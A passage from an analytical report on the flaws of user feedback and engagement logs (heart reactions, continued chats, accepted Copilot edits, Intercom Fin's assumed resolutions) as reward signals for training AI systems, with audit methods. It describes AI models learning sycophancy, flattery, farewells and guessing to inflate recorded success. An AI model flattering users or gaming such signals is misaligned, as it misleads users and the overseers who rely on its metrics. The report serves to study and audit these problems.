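The other reason is that users who leave hearts tend to come back. In a regression across users, those with a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The regression controlled for the number of prompts and image requests a user made on the first day, among other things. However, friendly people may leave more hearts and return more often whichever version of the assistant they get, so the regression can't show that an assistant that earns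 more hearts will keep more users.

Even if the link were causal, the effect in the live test would be tiny. Assuming the regression counts hearts per message, the 28% gain is an increase of 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. Comparing return rates between the randomly assigned groups would have given better evidence, but the paper reports no such comparison. Returning is also an engagement signal and has its own measurement errors.

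In a third experiment in the paper, the team took a public set of reply pairs from Anthropic and kept one reply from each pair, labelled 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on the pairs. This is good evidence that single labels can teach a model to rank replies. But each label still came from comparing two replies to the same prompt, so an emotional topic could not raise the share of positive labels, as it can with heart reactions.

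### Four biases in reactions to chat characters

Nie and colleagues, who work on Meta's chat characters, were more sceptical. They concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as a direct reward and described four biases.

| Bias | What users do | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore early clarifying questions and react to the final answer | To prefer wordy answers to clarifying questions |
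| Clicks at the end | Give a thumbs-up while thanking the character or saying good night | To reward flattery and farewells |
| Different ratios by task | Give a different mix of thumbs up and down in romantic role-play than in image generation | To recognise the task instead of judging the reply |
| Earlier mood | React to how the conversation has gone so far | To pay too much attention to earlier turns |

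The researchers do not report how large any of these biases is. The first two are more dangerous because they depend directly on the reply. Both are also consistent with Meta's main assistant asking fewer questions and saying goodbye more often after it was trained on heart reactions.

Delayed feedback can penalise a reply that improves the conversation. In an invented example, a direct answer gets a thumbs-up 1% of the time. A clarifying question gets one only 0.2% of the time, but it leads to a better answer, which gets one 1.6% of the time. Asking first therefore gets 1.8 thumbs-up per hundred conversations, while answering directly gets 1. A reward based only on the next reply would still favour the direct answer, because 1% is higher than 0.2%.

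Crediting the whole conversation would fix this example but make it harder to tell which reply deserved the credit. Sharma and colleagues describe this limitation in Claude's feedback data, where a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation.

The other two biases do harm mainly if they affect how the reward model scores replies, for example if it scores a romantic tone highly wherever it appears. An auditor can look for this by training a second model to predict clicks from the conversation without the final reply. If the second model predicts clicks almost as well as the full reward model, the full model has learned little from the clicks about the replies themselves.

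Thumbs-up clicks had some use for comparing whole versions. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up model and their main reward model gave similar win rates between versions. But the failure of version 12 gave them further reason not to train on the thumbs-up model directly.

### How people rate replies that agree with them

The best evidence on agreement comes from experiments, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* describes two. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, people showed the preference for sycophantic replies described earlier. They rated the quality of those replies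 about 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

Many participants may not have known they were rewarding agreement, since they described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other one. But in the second experiment, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified. Some of the difference may have arisen because participants disliked a chatbot that always blames the user.

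*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one given the same instructions on tone. In the study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of them and rated four kinds of support. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognising people's strengths, 0.54 higher for emotional support and 0.39 higher for giving certainty. For the fourth kind, practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. A thumbs-up combines all four in one mark, so a company could easily take it as evidence of better advice when users were grateful for encouragement.

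In another of their studies, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The sycophantic chatbot was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with, and these people were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

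The researchers also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than those who used the other chatbots. Yet they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. If the goal is to measure users' welfare, asking after every session how helpful the conversation was would not have revealed this problem.

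More flattery does not always bring higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement, the baseline had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. They measured accuracy by repeatedly challenging each version's answers to factual questions. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy topics with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

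| Version | Accuracy after challenges | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the objective version lowest, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. The baseline already agreed with users often, so making it agree more may have had little effect on ratings. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a difference of around 0.2 points.

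These results suggest that training on such ratings would discourage an ordinary assistant from becoming franker. It might not make the assistant more flattering, but it would not discourage flattery either, since the ratings did not fall significantly when accuracy dropped from 59.6% to 8.7%.

In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality when scored by an AI grader, so the objective version's greater accuracy brought no measurable benefit on this fairly easy task. The instructions changed both tone and agreement, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two. A warmer assistant might therefore disagree just as often and receive better ratings.

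Ratings can fall when flattery becomes too obvious. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies to personal and work conflicts, ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or affirming replies, then declined for sycophantic ones. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again at the most extreme level. Users who give hearts for warmth might therefore reward flattery that they would mark down if asked about competence.

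Ratings reward length as well as agreement. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had more weight in people's ratings than any other feature, although the survey of their priorities had never mentioned it. In their comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed replies, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The preference for length therefore partly reflects a real wish for more detail. But if a reward model applies the average preference to everyone, the assistant trained with it will write replies that are too long for the minority who want shorter ones.

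All these experiments asked people directly for their opinions, so they say little about who would have clicked unprompted.

### When the rater has no settled opinion

The same person can also score the same thing differently. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which paid raters scored AI replies or the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of essentially the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

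This inconsistency did more damage than random inconsistency would have, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore raised the average harm score, as well as flipping the 18.6% of majority verdicts mentioned earlier.

That figure should be compared with the result of removing the same number of raters at random, which would also flip some close verdicts. Consistent raters can also be wrong. The researchers do not settle whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

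The 18.6% figure doesn't apply to clicks, because it comes from people paid to score whatever they were shown. A user with no opinion about a greeting can ignore the button, so a log of clicks probably contains fewer invented opinions. It may contain more ratings that depend on the user's mood or on how the conversation ended.

### Tests of reliability and validity

The most direct test is to ask people why they clicked. After a random sample of clicks, the product can show a short question with answers such as "it was correct", "thanks", "goodbye" and "I agree". If half of all hearts turn out to mean "goodbye", the company should not treat hearts as ratings of quality.

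Longer interviews can reveal opinions that a multiple-choice question misses. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI system interviewed people about their experience with language models. Their explicit ratings were much more lenient than the opinions they gave in the interviews, and the two were only weakly correlated. Neither method reveals influences that people don't notice, such as flattery they mistake for objectivity.

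To measure reliability, an auditor can ask the same people to judge the same replies twice. If each verdict independently turns into its opposite with probability $\varepsilon$, two verdicts on the same reply disagree with probability

$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

If 20% of the repeated verdicts disagree, about 11% of single verdicts are random flips. The two verdicts should be far enough apart for people to forget their first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest varying the wording of equivalent items and, when people compare two replies, the order of the replies.

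Repeated ratings can't detect a stable bias. Someone who gives every flattering reply a thumbs-up, or always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", will pass the test because their ratings are consistent. The test is therefore good at detecting random error, which does little harm, but poor at detecting errors that depend on the reply, which matter more.

Asking users to rate a conversation again later can reveal errors they have since discovered for themselves. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects one rating after a conversation and another after a related event. If someone asks a chatbot for travel advice, a booking confirmation by email can trigger the second request. In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 conversations twice. Their trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downwards, but the result was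 only just significant (p = 0.045). Because the trial had so few people, it is better evidence that the method works than of how much ratings usually change.

A company could run a larger version the next day, asking some randomly chosen users immediately and others only a day later, so that nobody's first answer influences the second. Here are invented results, with 500 answers in each group.

| | Approve immediately | Approve a day later |
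|---|---|---|
| Agreeable replies | 75% | 62% |
| Frank replies | 65% | 68% |

Agreeable replies lead by 10 percentage points at first and trail by 6 a day later. This 16-point change has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A day is long enough for users to find out whether a recipe worked, but usually not whether a tax return was correct.

When users can't discover the error, experts have to judge the same replies. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) did this for questions about abuse through phones and other technology. Participants rated how confident they would be in following each reply and how difficult following it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between replies that experts considered perfect and imperfect, and participants agreed poorly with one another. Feeling confident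 about following advice differs from believing it is correct, but a confident user has little reason to leave a thumbs-down.

The experts should not see the clicks, and the auditor should compare results between kinds of reply. In an invented sample of replies with clicks, experts find 60 bad frank replies and 80 bad agreeable ones. Users gave a thumbs-up to 6 of the frank ones (10%) and 32 of the agreeable ones (40%). The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is good evidence of measurement error that favours agreement. Two experts should judge at least some of the replies independently. If they often disagree, the definition of the target value may be too vague to test clicks against.

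The same reply can also get different ratings in different interfaces. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that people judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers were shown gradually. A company that stores its answers to common questions and displays them instantly could therefore wrongly conclude that its assistant handles those questions badly. To check, it can randomly vary the display, or the position of the feedback button, while keeping the text the same.

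The button may also mean different things to different groups of users. The auditor can show new and experienced users the same replies, including frank and agreeable ones that experts consider equally good. If new users click it more often than experienced users do, but only for agreeable replies, the style the company favours will depend on how many new users it has.

These differences can also change over time. In Claude's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could disempower users became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the assistant had changed, users had become more willing to share personal problems, or different people were leaving feedback. To separate such explanations, a company can keep a fixed set of conversations and ask a new random sample of users to rate them every few months. Because the replies stay the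 same, any change in ratings beyond chance must come from the raters or from how the product asks for ratings.

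## Test what continued use, accepted edits and closed cases measure

Someone may send an assistant another message because they are enjoying the conversation, didn't understand the reply, or want to correct a mistake in it. Meta's measure for its chat characters counts all three as a success if the message arrives within ten minutes. It doesn't count a success when a user gets a recipe and leaves to cook it.

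This affects training when the reply itself determines whether people need to write again. Suppose users ask how to renew a passport. After a complete answer, 25% write again out of interest and 5% because something is unclear. After an answer that leaves out the fee, 10% write again out of interest and 35% to ask about the fee. The incomplete answer wins by 45% to 30%. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of 1 for each continued chat would multiply the odds of the incomplete answer by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. (These figures are invented.)

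Return visits are even harder to interpret because they are linked to a user rather than a particular reply. A programmer may come back the next day because yesterday's code worked, because it didn't, or because their employer pays for the tool. The company then has to decide which of yesterday's replies to credit for the return visit.

### Users who stay longer than they want

People can also keep using a product they would prefer to use less. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests ate the chips, but some hoped the host would take the bowl away.

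In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. One part of the user thinks ahead and knows what is worth the time, while an impulsive part reacts to the current item. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the thoughtful part, which could get a value of 1 by doing something else. After each item, the thoughtful part still wants more with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. With probability $p$, an item also appeals to the impulsive part, and the user moves on to the next item whether or not the thoughtful part wants more. They call $p$ the content's moreishness.

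A visit has two phases. In the first, the thoughtful part is still interested. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each brings a net gain of $\bar v-1$. In the second, only impulse keeps the user there. It lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs 1 in lost time. Adding the phases gives

$$\text{expected utility}=\frac{\bar v-1}{1-q}-\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad\text{expected length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

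A user who expects negative utility doesn't visit at all. The table uses invented values, with $\bar v=2$ throughout.

| Version | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the thoughtful part's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles its value and the other reduces that value to zero. A company that sees only the length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only the moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves users with zero utility. If moreishness rises any further, users quit altogether, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

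Engaging content isn't always bad in the model. If moreish items are also more valuable, length and utility can rise together for a while before they diverge. The company in the model wants its users to be happy but misreads what they do, so the problem doesn't depend on greed.

In the model, all users are alike and quit together. Real users differ, which makes the collapse easier to miss. Suppose half of an assistant's users spend 10 minutes a week with it and the other half spend 60. If the light users quit, average weekly use per active user rises from 35 minutes to 60, while total use falls by 14%.

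One of Meta's main measures, "engagement depth", has this weakness because Nie and colleagues calculate it only over people who used the product at least once during the test. They pair it with "engagement breadth", which measures how regularly everyone assigned to a version was active. Their fourteenth version gained 11.2% in depth and 8.8% in breadth, so the gain in depth probably did not come from losing light users. But each test lasted seven days, which is probably too short to detect regret that builds over months.

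### What Twitter users said they wanted

The best comparison of engagement with people's stated wishes comes from social media. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content ...* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

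Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The table shows how the tweets it chose differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users want to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Users want to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
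| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that judged the ranking by time spent would have seen only an improvement.

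The design provides good evidence of error that depends on the item, because the same people judged both sets of tweets and a generous rater would have been generous to both. However, it can't show which of the ten engagement signals caused the problem, and it covers only one platform at one time. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Stated preferences are not a perfect target either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much that person wanted to see them. This selection contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the algorithm's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A company that switches from engagement to stated preferences may therefore tell people more of what they already believe, much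 as sycophantic assistants do.

A more recent experiment suggests that a platform can rank posts by something other than engagement without annoying its users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a third that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

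These results may not apply to assistants. A feed competes for idle time, while many people open an assistant to get something done, and anger at political opponents has no obvious counterpart in a question about spreadsheets. The evidence from assistants themselves is less direct, because it comes from stated intentions rather than actual visits. In the sycophancy experiments described earlier, people said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side.

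Nie and colleagues found in a small study that Meta's model for predicting continued chats tended to score later versions higher, from the seventh to the twelfth. Yet the twelfth version failed its live test, so predicted continuation gave no clear warning of a drop in actual use, let alone in quality. The seventh version solved only 50.5% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the model they had started from. User logs didn't cause this loss, because that version predates the public launch. But no engagement measure would have revealed it, since people rarely chat with a character about algebra.

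An auditor can read a random sample of users' next messages and sort them into new requests, follow-up questions, repeated requests and corrections. To test whether impulse keeps people using the assistant, the company can ask randomly chosen users at the end of a session whether it was worth their time. If a new version lengthens sessions and lowers those ratings, impulse is the likelier explanation for the longer sessions.

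### Why GitHub's pull requests were poor training data

Operational records can mislead, although they look safer than engagement signals because a merged code change shows that somebody wanted the change. GitHub's experience with its coding assistant Copilot is an example. Copilot's next edit suggestions, launched in February 2025, predict the change a programmer will want to make next, such as renaming a variable in a second place after the programmer renames it in the first. GitHub first trained a model for this on its own pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit to colleagues for review.

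The resulting model was too cautious. It avoided unfinished code, tended not to change the line the programmer was typing and often suggested nothing. In internal testing it did worse than a language model without the special training.

GitHub identified four gaps in pull request data. Pull requests show the final state of the code but not the steps that led to it. They don't record the order of the edits, so the model couldn't learn when to make a change. They omit edits that programmers abandoned or rewrote. And they contain almost no cases in which the right decision was to leave the code alone.

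If anything, the last gap should have made the model suggest too much, because it had hardly ever seen "do nothing" as the right answer. Its caution probably came from the other gaps. The model had learned from finished, reviewed code and then had to work on half-written lines, which were unlike anything in its training data. GitHub doesn't test this explanation or publish figures for the failure, so we can't tell how much each gap contributed.

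In survey terms, the pull requests accurately measured which code colleagues approved, but GitHub needed to measure what a programmer wants at a given moment. More pull requests would not have helped. GitHub instead recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and the first model trained on these sessions beat the ordinary models. A smaller set of carefully chosen sessions worked better than a larger, less selective set.

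For later training, GitHub had a large reasoning model grade suggestions against written criteria, which made it possible to penalise bad suggestions explicitly. The team keeps revising the criteria as it finds new kinds of unhelpful edits. Because these criteria, rather than the log, now determine what is measured, they need the same scrutiny.

### A higher acceptance rate with fewer accepted edits

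Before each release, GitHub compared the new model with the existing one in a live test. The first three columns of figures below are GitHub's. The last two are calculations that assume all the changes are relative and that GitHub counts acceptances and hidden suggestions per suggestion shown.

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted edits | Hidden suggestions |
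|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% | −2.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% | −35.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% | −43.8% |

The November release has the largest rise in acceptance rate, but programmers accepted about 4.5% fewer edits, because $0.755\times1.265=0.955$. The April release has the smallest rise in acceptance rate and by far the largest in accepted edits. Ranking the releases by acceptance rate gives the opposite order from ranking them by accepted edits.

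An acceptance rate can rise even if no suggestion improves. Suppose a model shows 60 easy suggestions, of which programmers accept 30, and 40 hard ones, of which they accept 4. The acceptance rate is 34%. If the model stops showing the hard ones, the rate rises to 50%, but programmers lose four useful edits.

They also avoid 36 unwanted interruptions, which may be a good trade. Developers had told GitHub that the tool made too many suggestions, and GitHub deliberately reduced the number in May. Whether November's model was better depends on how many avoided interruptions are worth one lost edit, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

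For training, the safest denominator is every moment at which the model could have made a suggestion, including those when it made none. Cursor's reward for its Tab feature counts the moments without a suggestion by scoring them 0. An auditor can also report accepted, ignored and hidden suggestions per hour of programming, so that a change in one rate doesn't hide a change in volume.

### Accepted edits and edits that persist

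Programmers accept some suggestions and delete them a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, explains that the company first tuned Copilot's code completions for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The team therefore also began to optimise for the number of accepted characters that programmers keep. A new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

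Acceptance rate and the number of characters kept can favour different suggestions. In a hypothetical example, programmers accept 60% of five-character suggestions that close a bracket and keep all the text they accept. They accept 30% of 200-character functions and keep half the text they accept. Each function shown adds an average of 30 characters that stay in the code, compared with 3 for each bracket suggestion, even though programmers accept the bracket suggestions twice as often.

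Counting characters creates the opposite incentive, because verbose code has more characters to keep. GitHub had a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an early version wrote overly long completions with too many comments. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments, but doesn't say which part of the reward had caused the problem.

How long accepted code survives isn't always a better measure than how often suggestions are accepted. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues compared Copilot usage data with how productive users felt. Acceptance rate tracked perceived productivity better than measures of persistence did. One plausible reason is that a rough draft saves time even if the programmer rewrites most of it. But feeling productive is closer to momentary approval than to task success, so the result doesn't show that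 accepted code is more often correct.

Persistence also misses any mistake that nobody notices. Code with a rare security flaw can survive for years, and so can code that no one runs. Convoluted code may even persist because colleagues are afraid to change it, in which case the measure would favour a bad style. Conversely, a team may delete a good function because it has cancelled the feature that used it.

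The length of the follow-up also matters. An auditor who checks after a minute will catch suggestions that the programmer accepted just to read them properly. By the end of a month, more real faults will have surfaced, but more code will also have been deleted for reasons unrelated to quality. A company that trains a new model every few hours can't wait a month for its reward, but it can keep checking a random sample of old edits to see whether early persistence predicts later persistence equally well for short and long suggestions.

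Tests can expose broken code that stays in a project, provided they cover the part that is broken. Before release, GitHub inserts Copilot's suggestions into real projects and measures how often the result builds and passes the project's tests. It found that passing tests doesn't always match what developers prefer, so it also uses a language model and human experts to judge quality and style.

### Silence as a resolved case

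Customer support offers a clear documented example of a company counting silence as success. Intercom sells businesses an AI agent called Fin that answers their customers' questions, and charges $0.99 for each case Fin resolves. According to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

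A frustrated customer who gives up therefore counts as a resolved case, as Sher acknowledges. A customer who asked for more help can also count as resolved if the business has set Fin to collect information first and the customer then stops replying. But Intercom doesn't count a resolution if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it deducts a resolution if a customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

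That deduction misses customers who come back through a different channel, such as those who email or phone a few days later, as a participant in Intercom's user forum points out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). In another post, *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), a business customer reports that many of its conversations counted as assumed resolutions had not been resolved, mostly those with complex or personal questions. We can't tell from one customer's complaint how common this is, but it suggests that the error depends on the type of question.

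The error can also depend on the type of reply. Intercom counts a resolution if the customer leaves after Fin guesses at an answer, but not if the customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question. The following figures for 100 vague questions are invented and assume that Intercom counts a resolution whenever a customer's problem is solved.

| | Guess at once | Ask a clarifying question first |
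|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave before getting an answer | 0 | 25 |
| Problems solved | 40 | 60 |
| Problems not solved, customer leaves silently | 30 | 7.5 |
| Problems not solved, customer asks for more help | 30 | 7.5 |
| Recorded resolutions | 70 | 67.5 |

Asking first solves half as many problems again, but guessing produces more recorded resolutions. An agent that learned from this record would guess.

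Resolution outcomes very likely influence Fin's models. Fin's developers announced that they would train their own models to learn "from every successful resolution", starting with those that find and rank passages from a business's help pages. According to the description of Fin's model suite, the current models learned from de-identified records of past conversations. Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training* reports that Intercom credits reinforcement learning from real resolution outcomes for part of its advantage.

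None of these accounts makes clear whether an assumed resolution counts as a success in training. The company also has other signals, such as the language model rankings it used to guide the training of Fin's own ranking model. It reports the gains of its latest answering model as 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, which suggests that it trusts confirmed resolutions more than assumed ones. But a customer may confirm a resolution out of politeness, or before trying the advice.

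A business that uses Fin can check its own resolution figures. Fin's headline resolution rate combines confirmed and assumed cases, but Intercom also reports the two separately. Intercom has also marked as released a forum request for the share of customers who make contact again after an assumed resolution (*Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, 2026). This rate will still miss customers who gave up and never made contact again.

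The business has to contact a random sample of silent customers to find those whose problems were not solved. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 200 end in a confirmed resolution and 450 in one assumed from the customer's silence, for a resolution rate of 65%. If only 60% of a sample of 200 silent customers had their problem solved, and all confirmations are genuine, the true rate is 47%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points.

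### Health costs in place of health need

The companies' accounts don't measure how far their records depart from the target value, but a study of American health care did this for a different record. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, meant for those with the greatest health needs. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care in the coming year.

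Cost is an imperfect substitute for illness because it depends on people's access to care as well as how sick they are. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. At the score where the software automatically selected people for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

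Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software automatically selected for help. The researchers estimated that this share would have been 46.5% if the software had selected equally sick patients at the same rate regardless of race.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy on the recorded outcome would not have revealed the error. The hospital researchers found it only because they also had diagnoses and test results for the same patients. Testing Meta's heart model only on the outcome it predicts raises the same difficulty.

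The researchers could then correct much of the bias by changing what the model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with a model trained to predict costs, and 26.7% with one trained to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. Together with the manufacturer, the researchers also tried a score that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

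The hospital software ranks patients, so an error that varies between patients changes the result directly. An error of this kind mostly cancels out when training an assistant, so the auditor has to apply the hospital comparison to types of reply, checking how often each type succeeded among cases with the same recorded outcome. In the invented support example, 57% of the resolutions recorded after a guess were real, compared with 89% of those recorded after a clarifying question. An agent trained on recorded resolutions would learn to guess because of this gap.

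### Likely errors and how to check for them

In the table, a false positive is a reply that was bad by the chosen target value but the record counts as a success. A false negative is a good reply that the record misses or counts as a failure.

| Record | Likely false positives | Likely false negatives | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another message within minutes | Corrections, repeated questions, requests for something the reply left out | Users who got what they needed and left | Read and sort a random sample of next messages |
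| Long sessions and return visits | Habit, regretted use, unfinished tasks | Complete answers that leave no reason to return | Ask random users whether the session was worth their time; count everyone assigned to a version, including those who quit |
| Merged pull request | Faults that the reviewer overlooked | Useful intermediate edits and correct decisions not to edit | Record whole editing sessions from volunteers |
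| Accepted edit | Suggestions accepted to read them and then deleted; trivial completions | Suggestions that the programmer retypes by hand | Count per opportunity to suggest, and look again after an hour |
| Edit that persists | Unnoticed bugs, code that nobody runs | Useful drafts that the programmer rewrote; good code from cancelled projects | Run tests, and have experts judge random kept and deleted edits without knowing which is which |
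| Assumed resolution | Customers who gave up, telephoned or sent an email | Customers who solved the problem themselves after a clarifying question | Contact a random sample of silent customers, and match customers across channels |
| Confirmed resolution | Polite thanks, advice that later fails | Satisfied customers who say nothing | Ask again a week later |

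## Check how logged events become training labels

Before a company can train on logged events, software has to turn each raw event into a number, or label. Mistakes at this stage are called processing errors, and they can produce wrong labels even from a well-chosen record. They are easy to overlook because nobody reads millions of labels, and a mistake in one line of code can affect all of them.

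In an invented example, an assistant tells a traveller at 14:02 how much baggage her ticket includes. She says thanks, and the assistant wishes her a good trip. At 14:15, after checking the airline's website, she scrolls up and gives the baggage answer a thumbs-up. The table shows how a typical pipeline processes her click.

| Step | Choice | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The app sends each click to a server | Her phone is offline and the click never arrives |
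| Joining | A script attaches each click to the latest message | The goodbye gets the thumbs-up |
| Time window | The script counts reactions within ten minutes | The script treats the answer as having no reaction |
| Filtering | A privacy filter drops conversations with booking numbers | Answers that quote the user's ticket disappear from training |
| Labelling | Thumbs-up becomes 1 and everything else 0 | The answer gets the same label as one she disliked |
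| Resampling | The company keeps every 1 and a few of the 0s | A script that balances the data by reply length erases a real difference between long and short replies |

This click is unusually informative, because the traveller had checked the answer before giving it. A ten-minute limit would still discard it.

### Joining a reaction to a reply

Attaching some clicks to random replies does little harm, like the random flips described earlier. Attaching late clicks to the latest message is worse because that message is often a goodbye. Suppose 1,000 conversations each contain an answer followed by a goodbye, and 20 users give the answer a thumbs-up. If the script moves eight of those clicks to the goodbyes, goodbyes get a thumbs-up rate of 0.8%, although no user gave one a thumbs-up.

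Meta's assistant said goodbye more often after training on heart reactions, which users do leave on farewells. A company that saw the same change but hadn't checked how its software matched reactions to messages couldn't tell whether its users or its software had caused it.

A correct join identifies the message on which the user left feedback, but a different message may have prompted that feedback. Han and colleagues note that feedback late in a conversation may reflect earlier replies or the user's own prompts. The record also has to include the version of the assistant that wrote the reply, because some companies release several versions a day and feedback can arrive after that version has been replaced.

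### Ten minutes and ten seconds

A company must decide how long to wait before it can treat the absence of an event as a label. Nie and colleagues describe Meta's measure of continued chats, which allows ten minutes for another message. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) demonstrates a system that trains a code-completion model on programmers' reactions and waits ten seconds. The RLinf team had to add the recording step because the editor plugin it used did not report whether programmers accepted suggestions.

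| | Chat character | Code completion |
|---|---|---|
| Event that counts as success | The user sends another message | The programmer presses Tab |
| Time limit | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| What else ends the wait | Nothing stated | Any other edit |
| Label when time runs out | No continuation | Rejection |
| Likely mistake | A user returns after half an hour | A programmer is still reading |

The shorter, ten-second limit probably penalises long suggestions, because a programmer can judge a closing bracket at a glance but may need 15 seconds to read a 40-line function. Correcting a typing error before accepting the function also counts as a rejection. RLinf's team lacked enough real users, so it had a language model score the completions instead. The trained model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this doesn't show how much the ten-second rule matters.

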